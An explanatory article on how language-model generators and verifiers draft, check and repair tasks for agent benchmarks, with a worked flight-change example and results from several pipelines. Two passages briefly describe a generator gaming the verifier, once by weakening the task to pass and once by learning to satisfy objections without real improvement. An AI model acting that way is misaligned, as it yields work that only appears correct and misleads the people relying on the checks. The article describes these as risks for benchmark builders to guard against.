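# How language models write and check tasks for agent benchmarks

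## What an agent benchmark task contains and why models now write them

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system uses tools to do things such as look up a customer's order, edit a file or change a reservation. The system under test, the agent, is usually a language model inside a program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Each task needs a small working environment for the agent to act in and a way to check afterwards whether it acted correctly, whereas a question-and-answer test needs only questions and an answer key. Researchers wrote the early tasks largely by hand, but many now have one language model draft the tasks and a second model, often helped by ordinary code, check them.

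### The parts of a task

Every task starts from an instruction. In a conversational benchmark, the instruction goes to a second language model, the user simulator, instead of the agent. The simulator plays the customer and reveals the request over several turns. The task intent is what the customer wants done, including the relevant facts and constraints. The initial state consists of the records, files and settings that exist when the agent starts, and the tools are the functions the agent uses to read and change them. Some tasks also have a policy that defines what the agent may do. In an online shop, for instance, the agent may cancel an order only while the order is pending. The agent cannot see the reference solution, which is a stored sequence of actions that should complete the task, or the grader, which is the code or model that scores the agent's attempt.

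Some benchmarks omit several of these parts. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a computer's command line, has no simulated user. Each of its 89 tasks has an instruction, a packaged environment, a suite of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

The best-known conversational design is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that appeared in June 2024. Sierra, the company behind it, later released *𝜏³-Bench*, which also repairs some of the original tasks. The tasks come from an online shop and an airline. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *τ²-Bench* that the airline environment has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with twelve tools, six of which change records. Fifty tasks share this environment. A single task can contain many conditions. In one sample intent, a customer wants to book the same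 flight that she took on 10 May, but she does not know its number. She wants to bring a second passenger only if the total stays within $500, and she will pay only with one of her travel certificates.

### Final-state evaluation

A conversation like that can go right in many ways, so τ-bench checks the final state instead of comparing the conversation with a reference transcript. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call this final-state evaluation in *A Matter of TASTE*. Running the reference solution's tool calls a₁, …, aₙ in order on a copy of the initial state s₀ produces a target state s\*. The agent then starts from a fresh copy of s₀, talks with the user simulator and makes its own choice of tool calls, leaving a state s′. It passes if s′ is equivalent to s\*. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, state the rule with a second condition, that the agent must also have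 told the user the right information. Keren and colleagues note that most tasks leave this check out of the main score.

Lookups don't change the database, so an agent may make any number of them, in any order. However, a single yes-or-no check on the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. A mistake in the reference solution also makes the target state s\* wrong, so agents that do the task correctly fail.

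Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in June 2025 and graded it differently. An agent passes if the task's assertions about the final state hold, whether or not the rest of the state matches the reference run. The simulated customer also has tools in this domain and must operate a phone at the agent's direction. Tasks are built from small faults, each with initialization functions that cause it, solution functions that fix it and assertion functions that test the final state. In one sample task, the initialization turns on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card, the solution reverses both, and the assertion requires the phone's service status to be "connected". A program combined the functions of at most one fault from each of 15 groups to produce 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. An automatic check confirmed that all the assertions held after the solution had run, and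 that the task stayed unsolved until the last solution call.

### A flight-change task

An invented task, small enough to check by eye, shows the parts together. Dana Reyes holds booking R52 from Boston to Chicago on 12 May and wants to move it to a cheaper flight on the same day. She does not mind what time she travels. The airline has three flights:

| Flight | Departure | Fare type | Price | Free seats |
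|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (booked) | 08:00 | standard | $220 | 2 |
| B | 13:00 | standard | $160 | 4 |
| C | 18:00 | basic | $120 | 9 |

The policy has one rule: the agent may move a booking only to a flight of the same fare type. The agent has three tools, and the reference solution calls each of them once:

1. `get_booking("R52")`
2. `search_flights("Boston", "Chicago", "12 May")`
3. `change_booking("R52", "B")`

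The first two calls only read the database. The third changes it, and the grader compares the agent's final database with the result. In that result, R52 is on flight B at $160, flights A and B have three free seats each, flight C still has nine, and every other record is unchanged.

The `change_booking` tool would also accept flight C, because the fare rule exists only in the policy text. An agent that picks the cheapest flight therefore puts Dana on C and fails. An agent also fails if it explains the change to her perfectly but never makes the third call. An agent that searches the flights five times before moving her to B passes.

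The grader gives the right verdicts here only because the parts of the task are consistent. If someone raised only the price of B, to $230, the reference solution would still run without an error, but the grader would now require a move to a more expensive flight, and an agent that sensibly declined would fail. If Dana's instructions omitted her booking number, the agent could not find her record, because none of its tools searches by name. Shi and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they rewrote the public airline and retail domains so that models could not rely on memorized rules. For every policy value they replaced, they had to re-derive the database, the supporting documents and the evaluation to keep them consistent.

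In a valid task, the agent can reach the goal with the information and tools it has, and the grader accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work. Draft tasks have three common flaws. An unsolvable task can't be completed by any agent with the information and tools available, for example when flight B is full but the grader still requires R52 to be on it. An ambiguous task's wording permits several outcomes, but the grader accepts only some of them, for example when C is also a standard fare but the grader accepts only B. A leaking task gives away the answer or the steps to it, for example when Dana opens the conversation by asking for flight B.

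### Slow to write, quick to saturate

Making a task by hand takes hours. Some of the more complex tasks in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office work, took more than ten hours each to design, build, test and verify. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports at least 1,000 hours of human labour for 130 web-search tasks and the scripts that judge them, or nearly eight hours per task. Much of the effort goes into the grader. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the answer key takes more effort than any other part of a benchmark. It cites OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, where the evaluator for each task took twice as much effort as the task itself.

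Agent benchmark tasks do not stay useful for long. When Barres and colleagues released the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the best model they tried solved 49% of them on a first attempt. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a score of 98.7%, with a brief, general instruction added to the agent's prompt. OpenAI left out the airline tasks because of "lower-quality ground truth grading". The pattern extends beyond τ²-bench. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, gives a frontier score of 0.97 out of 1 on function-calling tests, although that figure takes the best agent for each task, so a single agent may not reach it. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that laboratories publish with their flagship models, and found that only a third of a card's agent results could be compared with those of the same laboratory's previous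 flagship.

Another possible response to saturation is to change the scoring. Dong and colleagues argue that much of the saturation comes from pass/fail scoring, and that graded credit, such as for how fast a program runs rather than only whether it beats a threshold, can separate the best models on existing tasks. But graded credit needs a quantity to measure, and they found no task that tests one in a sample of 20 from τ²-bench. Dana's booking, for example, can only be right or wrong, depending on whether it is on flight B. For customer service, new tasks look like the more practical remedy, and experts can still write hard ones. In the banking domain that Sierra added, where agents must search 698 documents, the best model at release solved about 25% of the tasks. The bottleneck is the reliance on experts, which Barres and colleagues named as an obstacle in their own work when they called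 for research on automating task writing.

### BenchAgents and the division of labour

Earlier projects had used prompt templates and special-purpose programs to produce test data, but people had to design each generator for a narrow domain. *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, first posted in October 2024) gave much of this design work to models. It divided the work among four agents, all running on GPT-4o. A planning agent turns a description of the desired benchmark into parameters, constraints, quality checks and metrics. A generation agent writes code to sample parameter values, then writes the prompts. A verification agent tests each result for clarity, completeness, consistency, feasibility and complexity, using code for some checks and a model's judgement for others. An evaluation agent supplies the code or prompts for scoring the models under test. The developer can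 review and edit the work at every stage.

Butt and colleagues built two benchmarks of 2,000 instances each, and feasibility was easier to check in one than in the other. The first asks a model to find a meeting time that suits everyone's calendar. Code can test whether any slot satisfies all the constraints, and 93% of the drafts passed. The second asks a model to write a long text under constraints on its content. No program can settle whether such a text is possible, so a model judged feasibility, and only 73% passed, partly because the generation agent tended to set requirements for position and sequence that contradicted each other. When people annotated 50 drafts from each set, the model-based checks matched their verdicts 86% to 96% of the time on the calendar drafts and 76% to 96% of the time on the text drafts. Butt and colleagues regard this as reliable, although the feasibility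 check on texts disagreed with the annotators on about one draft in four.

These were single-prompt tests, without tools or a database to keep consistent. BenchAgents also discarded any instance that failed a check. Many later pipelines instead return the objections to the model that wrote the draft and ask it for a revision. Human teams have long revised tasks this way. For *DSAgentBench* (2026), a set of 275 data-science tasks, one annotator wrote each task and its evaluation logic, and a second assessed the instructions, ran the task with a baseline agent and checked the evaluator. Both approved 86% of the tasks at first and revised the rest until they agreed.

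The generator is the model that drafts a task or part of it and revises it after feedback. The verifier is the model, program or combination of the two that decides whether a drafted task is fit to keep. The grader judges an agent's attempt at the finished task. Many papers use "verifier" to mean the grader. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a verifier is a program that returns a pass or a fail on an agent's attempt, and *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same sense. The distinction matters because a faulty verifier lets a bad task into the benchmark or discards a good one, while a faulty grader misjudges agents' work each time someone runs the benchmark.

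### Training tasks and benchmark tasks

Several methods for generating tasks come from work on training data. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the basic conditions, which are the same for training and benchmarks: tasks that an agent can execute, valid solutions and reliable graders. Bad tasks are a bigger problem in benchmarks. In a large training set, a bad task wastes computation and makes the training signal noisier, but in a benchmark of 50 tasks, one unsolvable task lowers every agent's maximum score by two percentage points. Small errors can also change a ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Dong and colleagues found that agents next to each other in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks. Butt and colleagues write that methods for synthesizing training data do not usually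 carry over to evaluation, which has stricter requirements for quality and diversity.

Bad tasks also harm training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in raw web environments written by models could be completed. Agents trained in these environments did poorly because faulty environments caused many of their failures, and training in verified environments gave better results. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a model-run audit of three pools of candidate training tasks, which rated 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of them clean. The audit can miss faults or flag sound tasks, but the most common fault it found in all three pools was a grader too weak to reject wrong work, which affected 40% to 67% of the tasks. A benchmark drawn from such a pool would give agents credit for work they had not done.

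## The generator and verifier loop, step by step

The loop of drafting, checking and revising fits in a few lines, where K is the repair budget, the largest number of revisions before the loop gives up:

```
draft = generator(context)
repairs = 0
repeat:
    objections = verifier(draft)
    if there are no objections:
        keep the draft and stop
    if repairs == K:
        discard the draft and stop
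    draft = generator(context, draft, objections)
    repairs = repairs + 1
```

The loop ends the first time the verifier accepts a version. This rule, called early stopping on pass, saves model calls, but a single mistaken acceptance lets a bad task through. With K = 3, the verifier examines at most four versions of a task.

Pipelines tend to allow only a few revisions per draft. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which writes tasks for agents that operate a computer, allows two. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which synthesizes training examples for tool use, allows three. Zeng, Liu and colleagues found that one or two retries fix most of the errors the generator can correct, and that drafts needing more retries often have basic errors in meaning. Their revision request contains the original prompt, the failed output and the specific problems, such as an unmatched bracket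 in a tool call.

The verifier is often a series of checks, starting with those that take the least compute. In *RODS* (2026), another pipeline for training data, code reruns the reference solution in a fresh environment, confirms that every tool in it exists and limits the length of the parameters. After these checks, a model judges whether the request matches the solution and sounds natural. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same order in a loop that revises prompts instead of tasks. Each revised prompt goes back through the mechanical checks before a model grades it again.

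### What each side sees

The generator's context may include the tools, the policy and a sample of the records. After a rejection, it also includes the failed draft and the verifier's objections. The verifier usually sees the whole task, including the reference solution and either the full state or the changes the solution makes to it. The agent under test has only the tools, the policy and what the simulated user tells it.

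This makes the verifier's job easier than the agent's. To approve Dana's flight change, a verifier only has to confirm that flight B is cheaper, has the same fare type, leaves on the right day and has a free seat, while the agent has to find flight B. A model can therefore check some tasks that it can't reliably solve.

But knowing the answer can also make a verifier miss a fault in the task. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns about reference solutions that go straight to the answer without exploratory steps, because they may rely on facts that the instructions never state. For example, if Dana's instructions omit her booking number, a reference solution that starts with `get_booking("R52")` still runs without errors, and a verifier that reads "R52" there may not notice that the number is missing from the instructions.

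One remedy is to add a solver that has only the information the agent will have. In *HERA* (2026), a separate model attempts each drafted task using only the public instruction, the tool definitions and the results of its own calls. The pipeline finalizes the rules for checking the result before this solver starts, and a successful run becomes the candidate reference solution. If the solver fails, the pipeline revises or rejects the task. However, a sound task can look broken if it is too hard for the solver.

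### Four rounds of the flight-change task

Suppose a generator is drafting Dana's task. The airline now has a fourth flight, D, on 13 May, with a standard fare of $150 and five free seats, so that the date matters. The reference solution moves booking R52 to flight B in every round, and the grader accepts nothing else.

| Round | What the draft contains | What the verifier finds | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
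| 1 | Dana wants to move R52 to a cheaper flight to Chicago, at any time of day. | Ambiguous: B and D both fit the request. | Say that she wants to travel on 12 May. |
| 2 | Dana wants to move R52 to flight B on 12 May. | Leakage: the request names the answer. | Remove the flight number and keep the date. |
| 3 | Dana wants to move R52 to a cheaper flight on 12 May. The flight records now show no free seats on B. | Unsolvable: the third call of the reference solution fails, and no other flight meets the conditions. | Give flight B at least one free seat. |
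| 4 | The request is the same, and B has four free seats. | No objections. | None; the loop stops. |

The fix for the problem in round 1 caused the leak in round 2. Naming the flight removed the ambiguity, but it also meant the agent no longer needed to search or compare fares. Rewriting the records then accidentally introduced another problem, the full flight in round 3. Because revisions can break parts that were sound before, the verifier has to repeat all its checks on every version.

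Running the reference solution would have exposed only the fault in round 3. In the first two rounds, all three calls succeed, and the fault is in how the answer relates to the request, which usually takes a model or a person to judge. The task needed three revisions, so a loop limited to two would have discarded it.

In round 3, the generator could also take the shortcut of leaving flight B full and changing the reference solution so that the agent doesn't change the booking. The task would then be solvable, but it would no longer test whether an agent can change a booking.

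### APIGen-MT: code checks and a committee

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Salesforce, uses a loop of this kind to produce training data in τ-bench's shop and airline environments. It first generates a blueprint and checks it, then turns it into a conversation. A blueprint contains the user's instruction, the reference actions and the information that the agent should give the user.

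Code checks the blueprint first. A format check confirms that all the parts are present and the tool calls are well formed. An execution check runs each action in a simulated environment and records the changes to the database as a "diff", a list of differences between the old and new states. For the policy checks, which come next, Prabhakar and colleagues translated the domain's rules into small Python tests that run on the record of the whole sequence. These tests can catch an action that would have been allowed if an earlier action had not changed the state. In Dana's case, a test for the fare rule would reject a reference solution that moved her to flight C, even though the booking tool would accept the move.

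Blueprints that survive go to a committee of language models. Each judge receives the instruction, the actions, the expected outputs, descriptions of the tools and the diff. It gives a score of 0 or 1 on each of four criteria:

- correctness: the actions carry out the instruction;
- completeness: the instruction has enough detail, and the actions cover all of it;
- satisfaction: the outputs answer the user's requests for information;
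- creativity: the scenario is plausible and not trivial.

A majority vote decides each score, and the blueprint passes if the average is above a threshold. The diff shows the judges what the actions changed, so they don't have to work it out from the calls, and the prompt specifies that there should be no extraneous changes. However, no criterion directly covers whether the instruction reveals the steps, so the second version of Dana's task could satisfy the first three criteria and lose a point only for creativity.

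When a blueprint fails, another model, which doesn't judge the task itself, reads the judges' comments and scores, looks for where the judges agree and disagree, and writes a short summary of what the generator should change. The generator then revises the blueprint, up to three times for the shop and five times for the airline.

Long tasks fail more easily because each added step may conflict with a policy or fail to match the instruction. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore build them from short blueprints that have already passed and share the same user persona. They join the action sequences and rerun the policy tests, since two valid tasks can conflict, for example when one returns an order and the other cancels it. The generator then writes one instruction that covers all the actions, and the combined task goes back to the committee.

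With the feedback loop, 70% of task configurations succeeded, compared with 28% without it. Both figures count acceptance by the pipeline's own checks, so they measure how productive the loop is, not how many of the accepted tasks were valid.

### AssetForge: two checks on the same version

Liu, Tang and Chen (2026) also made training tasks in *AssetForge*, for agents that do office work in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets. Their generator starts with a complete specification in plain language, including every business rule that affects the correct outcome. It derives the request, the initial state and the assertions about the final state from that specification. Before submitting the task, it runs two programs to confirm that a worked solution satisfies all the assertions and that doing nothing fails at least one.

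One task is a billing run for a recording studio. An email lists a 12-hour session and a charge of EUR 1,740, but according to a Slack message, a partner rate of EUR 60 an hour applies to it, so the agent has to bill EUR 720. The task has 22 assertions, some of which check that the agent left other sessions untouched.

After the generator submits a task, a code check called the Gate tests its format and runs it in the benchmark's software. If the task fails, it goes back to the generator with the reason. If it passes, a model reviews what code cannot easily settle: whether the task meets its requirements, whether the agent can reach the evidence it needs, whether the request and the records describe the same problem, and whether the assertions cover the intended outcome. The same version must pass both checks, which would catch the accident in Dana's third round, where a change to satisfy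 a reader broke the execution.

The generator also must not weaken the goal when it revises a task. It can correct the records, the assertions or the worked solution, but it has to preserve the request and the business rules. The shortcut of leaving Dana's booking where it is would break this rule. The loop discards any task that still fails after two rounds of repair. Liu and colleagues also mention FACET, a pipeline for command-line tasks that aims its repairs at the inconsistent parts of a task.

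They ran the pipeline with and without a library of ready-made construction material:

| | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts started | 8,469 | 6,665 |
| Accepted at first submission | 5,880 (69.43%) | 5,913 (88.72%) |
| Rejected at first, then repaired | 120 of 2,589 | 87 of 752 |
| Accepted in the end | 6,000 (70.85%) | 6,000 (90.02%) |

In both arms, GLM-5.3 wrote and reviewed the tasks through the same sequence of self-checks, Gate, review and repair. The arms differed in the material available to the generator before it began. The library has 61 components, including application interfaces, record structures, places to put policy text and types of assertion, and the generator's instructions explain how to use them. Without the library, the generator had to rebuild this groundwork for every task. The 19-point rise in first-submission acceptance therefore supports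 the value of better starting material but provides little evidence about the value of feedback.

Repair contributed much less. It raised the yield, the share of started drafts that end up accepted, by only 1.3 points with the library and 1.4 points without it. With the library, each of the 87 rescues took at least 16 revision calls on average, including calls on tasks that still failed. One likely reason is that the generator had already fixed the easy errors during its self-checks, so the drafts that failed the Gate were the difficult ones.

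Acceptance also depends on how many things in a task can be wrong. Tasks made with the library had 22.2 assertions on average, compared with 42.4 for the others, which may have helped them pass the checks, although the library tasks involved more applications. Results on a public benchmark of office tasks provide some outside evidence that the tasks were useful. A model trained on the 6,000 library tasks solved 41.17% of the benchmark, while the same model trained on the other 6,000 solved 30.33%.

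### What makes feedback useful

Two other studies varied the feedback, which AssetForge did not. Neither was about benchmark tasks, so they show how models respond to criticism in general.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) used 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If the plan failed, the model could try again, with at most four calls per game. The program returned one of four kinds of feedback. The table shows how many games each model won.

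| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The error message only | 14 | 8 |
| The position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the list of valid alternatives. In one game the model tried to open a chest that was already open. Being told which command had failed did not lead it to a better one, but seeing a list of the 12 commands possible at that point did. The models won hardly any more games with labelled fields than with prose, although they needed slightly fewer calls. Extra attempts helped little without better information. In a subset of 15 games, neither model won any more games with a limit of eight calls than with four when it saw only the error message.

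A task verifier can sometimes supply alternatives in the same way. If flight B is full, a database query can list the flights that still have seats. Listing all the good ways to reword an ambiguous request is harder, so the verifier may only be able to name the conflicting readings.

Ray and Goyal also ran 15 programming problems in which the model's code was checked against one visible test during the loop and a hidden set afterwards. Qwen's first answers all passed the visible test, but one failed the hidden set. No form of feedback could have helped with that answer, because the loop never detected the error. By the same logic, a loop that doesn't check for leakage won't repair a leak, however well worded its feedback is.

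The other study, *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026), is about arranging furniture in 3D rooms. A model wrote many small checking programs for each room description, and the researchers combined the programs' votes using about ten layouts labelled by a person. The generator had up to ten attempts to pass. Over five room descriptions, it needed an average of 2.21 attempts when it received messages explaining the faults, and 6.37 when it received only its failed layout and a pass-or-fail verdict. A human evaluator approved 89.6% of the layouts made with detailed feedback and 65.6% of those made with binary feedback, although binary feedback gave better layouts for one of the five rooms.

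The same experiment shows that a short loop can still produce poor results. With a single vision model as the judge, the generator needed only 2.87 attempts, but the human evaluator approved just 40.8% of the results. For one room, the layouts were slightly worse than those made with no verifier, because the judge passed many that the evaluator rejected.

At least one benchmark project gives human task authors detailed feedback. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a review agent reads each draft and its environment, identifies the faulty component, explains which design criterion it breaks and suggests a direction for the revision. The author can repeatedly revise the task and get new feedback. Two human reviewers must then accept the task before it enters the benchmark.

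Feedback also has to be right, and this may depend on which model gives it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave one model 100 olympiad mathematics problems, had a reviewer accept or reject each answer, and allowed one revision after a rejection. The same model, used as the reviewer, rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, while a reviewer from another model family rejected one. Only 15% of the same-model reviewer's rejections led to a correct answer, compared with 43% of the other reviewer's.

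The solver kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections, which limited the damage. In the other three cases, it changed its answer to a wrong one. Keeping a draft unchanged helps a task generator less, because the draft goes back to the same verifier. If the verifier repeats its mistake, the generator either makes a sound task worse or uses up the task's budget. Tanveer's experiment is a small pilot with one solver, but it is a reason to use different model families for the generator and the verifier. AssetForge used the same model for both roles in each arm.

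### Repairing a draft or drawing a new one

The generator can also discard a rejected draft and start again from the same context. Repair should be compared with this alternative, because any second attempt has some chance of success. APIGen-MT's rise from 28% to 70% does not separate the effect of repair from that of extra attempts. If each fresh draft had an independent 28% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass with probability 1 − 0.72⁴, or about 73%. Real redraws would probably do worse, because failures would cluster in the harder contexts, but extra attempts alone could still account for much of the gain.

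In a direct comparison of ways to construct tasks, repairing candidates saved only slightly more of them than redrawing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection*, generated tasks for robots in simulated kitchens. Repair could change the objects and the layout, but not the fixed requirements of the task. It saved 97.2% of the initial candidates. Redrawing already saved 96.5%, so repair had little room to improve on it. Repair also took longer per saved task (23.3 seconds versus 21.6) and used more model calls (0.31 versus 0.12). Saved tasks were not always valid: in the full production run, the pipeline saved 81% of its construction attempts, but only 62% passed the physical checks.

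A programming study, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), also found that small models did better at retrying failed problems when they didn't see their failed code. With up to eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the problems when it started afresh and 68.8% when it saw its old code and the test output. Verma attributes this to anchoring on the old code. Models that saw their own code returned a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied.

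Stronger models seem to benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from one with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that repair did better relative to redrawing in more capable models. Two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. The models repaired about 77% of the errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of the logical mistakes. The generators in recent task pipelines are much stronger than Verma's models, so anchoring probably hurts them less. But the faults that remain in a task after the code checks are mostly faults of meaning, which are closer to logical mistakes.

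Some feedback would help just as much if the generator had it before the first draft. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) compared kinds of feedback for models that write code to control robots. Fixed guidance worked about as well as guidance chosen to match the failure, and supplying it from the start gave similar success with fewer tokens. AssetForge's results also suggest this, since its library increased acceptance far more than repair did. If a verifier keeps finding the same problem, the fix belongs in the generator's first prompt.

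There is more reason to repair a failed task than a failed program, because a new draft of the task may be a different and easier task, while a new program still has to solve the same problem. Zeng and colleagues argue that filter-only pipelines tend to discard difficult examples and keep short requests, simple tools and overly explicit instructions. ToolLoop chooses the combination of tools first, then repairs the request and the calls around that combination.

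Repair has its own bias. In the loop that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, the model that writes the revisions keeps the whole conversation, including the objections to its earlier drafts, so it can learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the job better. Starting a fresh draft removes that history. A pipeline could combine the two methods by repairing a draft once or twice and then starting a new session with the same task intent. This would keep the difficult request but drop the failed draft and the verifier's objections.

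## How a generator arrives at a task intent

According to *ISE* (2026), which describes a way to synthesize records of agents at work on a computer, a model asked for tasks with no constraints beyond the tools and the policy keeps returning to a narrow range of requests. The ISE pipeline draws a persona, a set of task domains and two other properties independently for each intent, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the lists. Some combinations will make poor tasks, because independent draws can give a persona work that such a person would never do.

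Other pipelines settle one part of the task first and have a model write the rest around it. Each choice makes some defects more likely than others:

| Settled first | What the generator still has to write | Defects to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | A request that brings the rules into play, and the records behind it | Rules that don't belong in one conversation; details missing from the request |
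| A persona and an event | The request, the grader and the reference solution | Older records that contradict the grader |
| A user's goal | The files and the checks | Results that code can't check |
| A tool sequence | A reason for each call, its arguments and the records | Contrived requests; instructions that dictate the steps |

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes other starting points. Some pipelines rework existing material, for example by masking an answer. In others, an agent explores an environment and a model then writes tasks based on what happened.

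### Policy rules: IntellAgent

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) starts from the rules that the agent must follow. A model, GPT-4o in the paper's experiments, reads the agent's instructions or the company's policy document, extracts the individual rules and rates the difficulty of each. It also scores every pair of rules from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to come up in the same conversation. The rules and their difficulties become the nodes of a weighted graph, and the pair scores become its edge weights.

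A random walk on this graph picks the rules for a task. The program draws a target difficulty from a chosen range and a first rule from the whole policy, both uniformly. It then moves from a rule g to a rule h with a probability proportional to the score E of that pair:

```
P(h | g) = E(g, h) / (sum of E(g, h′) over all rules h′ linked to g)
```

If a rule about changing flights has scores of 8, 6 and 2 with three other rules, the walk moves to them with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The program adds up the difficulty of each rule it visits and stops once the total reaches the target, so the total can exceed the target if the last rule is hard.

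To show why they weight the walk, Levi and Kadar start from a rule about travel insurance on a changed reservation. Always following the highest score leads only to more rules about changes, while choosing uniformly at random leads to unrelated rules about refund times and cabin classes. The weighted walk gives one rule about changes and one about cancellations, which a single customer might well bring up together. The scores are a model's guesses about what customers ask, and Levi and Kadar suggest deriving them from real conversations instead.

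A model then turns the rules into a request and an initial state. It first writes the scenario with symbols for the people, orders and addresses, then creates a record for each symbol and puts the real values into the text. In one published example, a customer named Emma Jones wants to change her default address, and midway through the conversation she asks about her spouse's order, which the agent must not discuss. The model filled in the names, the order number and the old address, but left the symbol "A2" in place of the new address. The user simulator would have to make up an address, and a final-state grader would have no expected address to compare it with. IntellAgent avoids the grading problem because a model grades the conversation by which rules the agent broke, without a target state, but the request is still incomplete.

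Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 such tasks for each of τ-bench's two environments. Six models' success rates on these tasks correlated with their success rates on τ-bench at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop. This suggests that the tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones, but six models is a small sample, and defects that lowered every model's success rate equally would not change the correlation.

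### A persona and an event: Claw-Anything

*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, starts with a short sketch of an invented person, such as a senior engineer on Saudi construction projects who signs off only on work he has checked on site. In each round, the pipeline draws an event from a prepared pool, which contains both events that can become the basis for a task and noise, such as an email that the person drafts and discards. A model adapts the event to the person and adds matching records, activity logs and personal details. At selected rounds, the pipeline takes a snapshot of the accumulated data, and a model writes a request, a grader and a reference solution for it. The benchmark's tasks average about 108,000 words of stored records and 84,000 words of logs.

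The seeds describe a kind of difficulty but don't specify the request. In one, the calendar and other official sources show nothing unusual, but a chat message reveals a conflict that the agent has to find and weigh. For a delivery rider, the conflict could be a road closure reported in a group chat; for an office worker, it could be a promise made in a message.

A long history makes the tasks more lifelike, but every added record can contradict the answer. The model that writes the grader receives only noise-free information produced together with the task. *Claw-Anything* argues that this makes the grader reliable, but it also means the model can't detect conflicts with older records. Suppose an earlier noise event had put Dana in a meeting until 14:00 on 12 May. Her flight at 13:00 would no longer suit her, and an agent that read her calendar would be right to hesitate, yet the grader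 would still require flight B. Filtering by code and by a model has to catch such cases. People also reviewed the 200 benchmark tasks, but not the pipeline's 2,000 training environments.

### A user's goal: OpenComputer

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks for agents that operate 33 desktop applications. Their generator proposes realistic goals before it is given information about which results the grading code can inspect, because a model given the available checks would tend to propose goals that are easy to check. The pipeline then drops goals that are too short or trivial, or that would be hard to supply with coherent files. It keeps a goal if existing code can check the result. If the result can be inspected but no code checks it yet, the pipeline writes a new check. After these steps, it creates the files and settings the task needs.

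Goals proposed this freely sometimes lead to results that code can't fully check. In Draw.io, a diagram editor, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because each had a criterion their code could not check. That is a small number compared with 1,000 tasks, but the loss falls on visual and spatial work. The pipeline also reviews each application's tasks for missing features, and prioritizes gaps where it can reliably check the result. The limits of checking by code therefore still affect which tasks the benchmark includes, but later in the process.

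### Tool sequences: TASTE

A tool sequence is the ordered list of tool names in a reference solution, without the arguments. Authors usually write a scenario first and derive the sequence from it, so the tool combinations a benchmark tests depend on which scenarios they think of. In a corrected version of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, the reference solutions contain only 30 different sequences, with fewer than three calls on average.

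Keren and colleagues reverse the order. Their method, TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), samples tool sequences first and then has a model invent a customer who would need them. The sampler is a trigram model, which chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it. It keeps two tables of counts. C⁺(c, t) is the number of times tool t has followed the pair of tools c in plausible sequences, and C⁻(c, t) is the corresponding count for implausible ones. Each table gives a smoothed score:

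```
S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (sum of C⁺(c, t′) over all tools t′ + m·λ₀)
S⁻(t | c) = the same, with C⁻ in place of C⁺
```

Here m is the number of tools, and λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps the score of a combination that has not yet occurred above zero. The sampler then favours tools that are common in plausible sequences and rare in implausible ones:

```
P(t | c) ∝ ( S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λneg )^T(k)
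```

The weight λneg controls how much the implausible sequences count. Keren and colleagues set it to 1; at 0, the sampler would ignore those sequences. The exponent T(k) = 1 + 2·exp(−k/1500) falls from 3 at the start to about 1.27 after 3,000 attempts. They call it a temperature, but unlike a language model's usual temperature, a higher value concentrates the choice on the best-scoring tools. The sampler therefore favors those tools more strongly at first, while its counts are poor, and explores more later.

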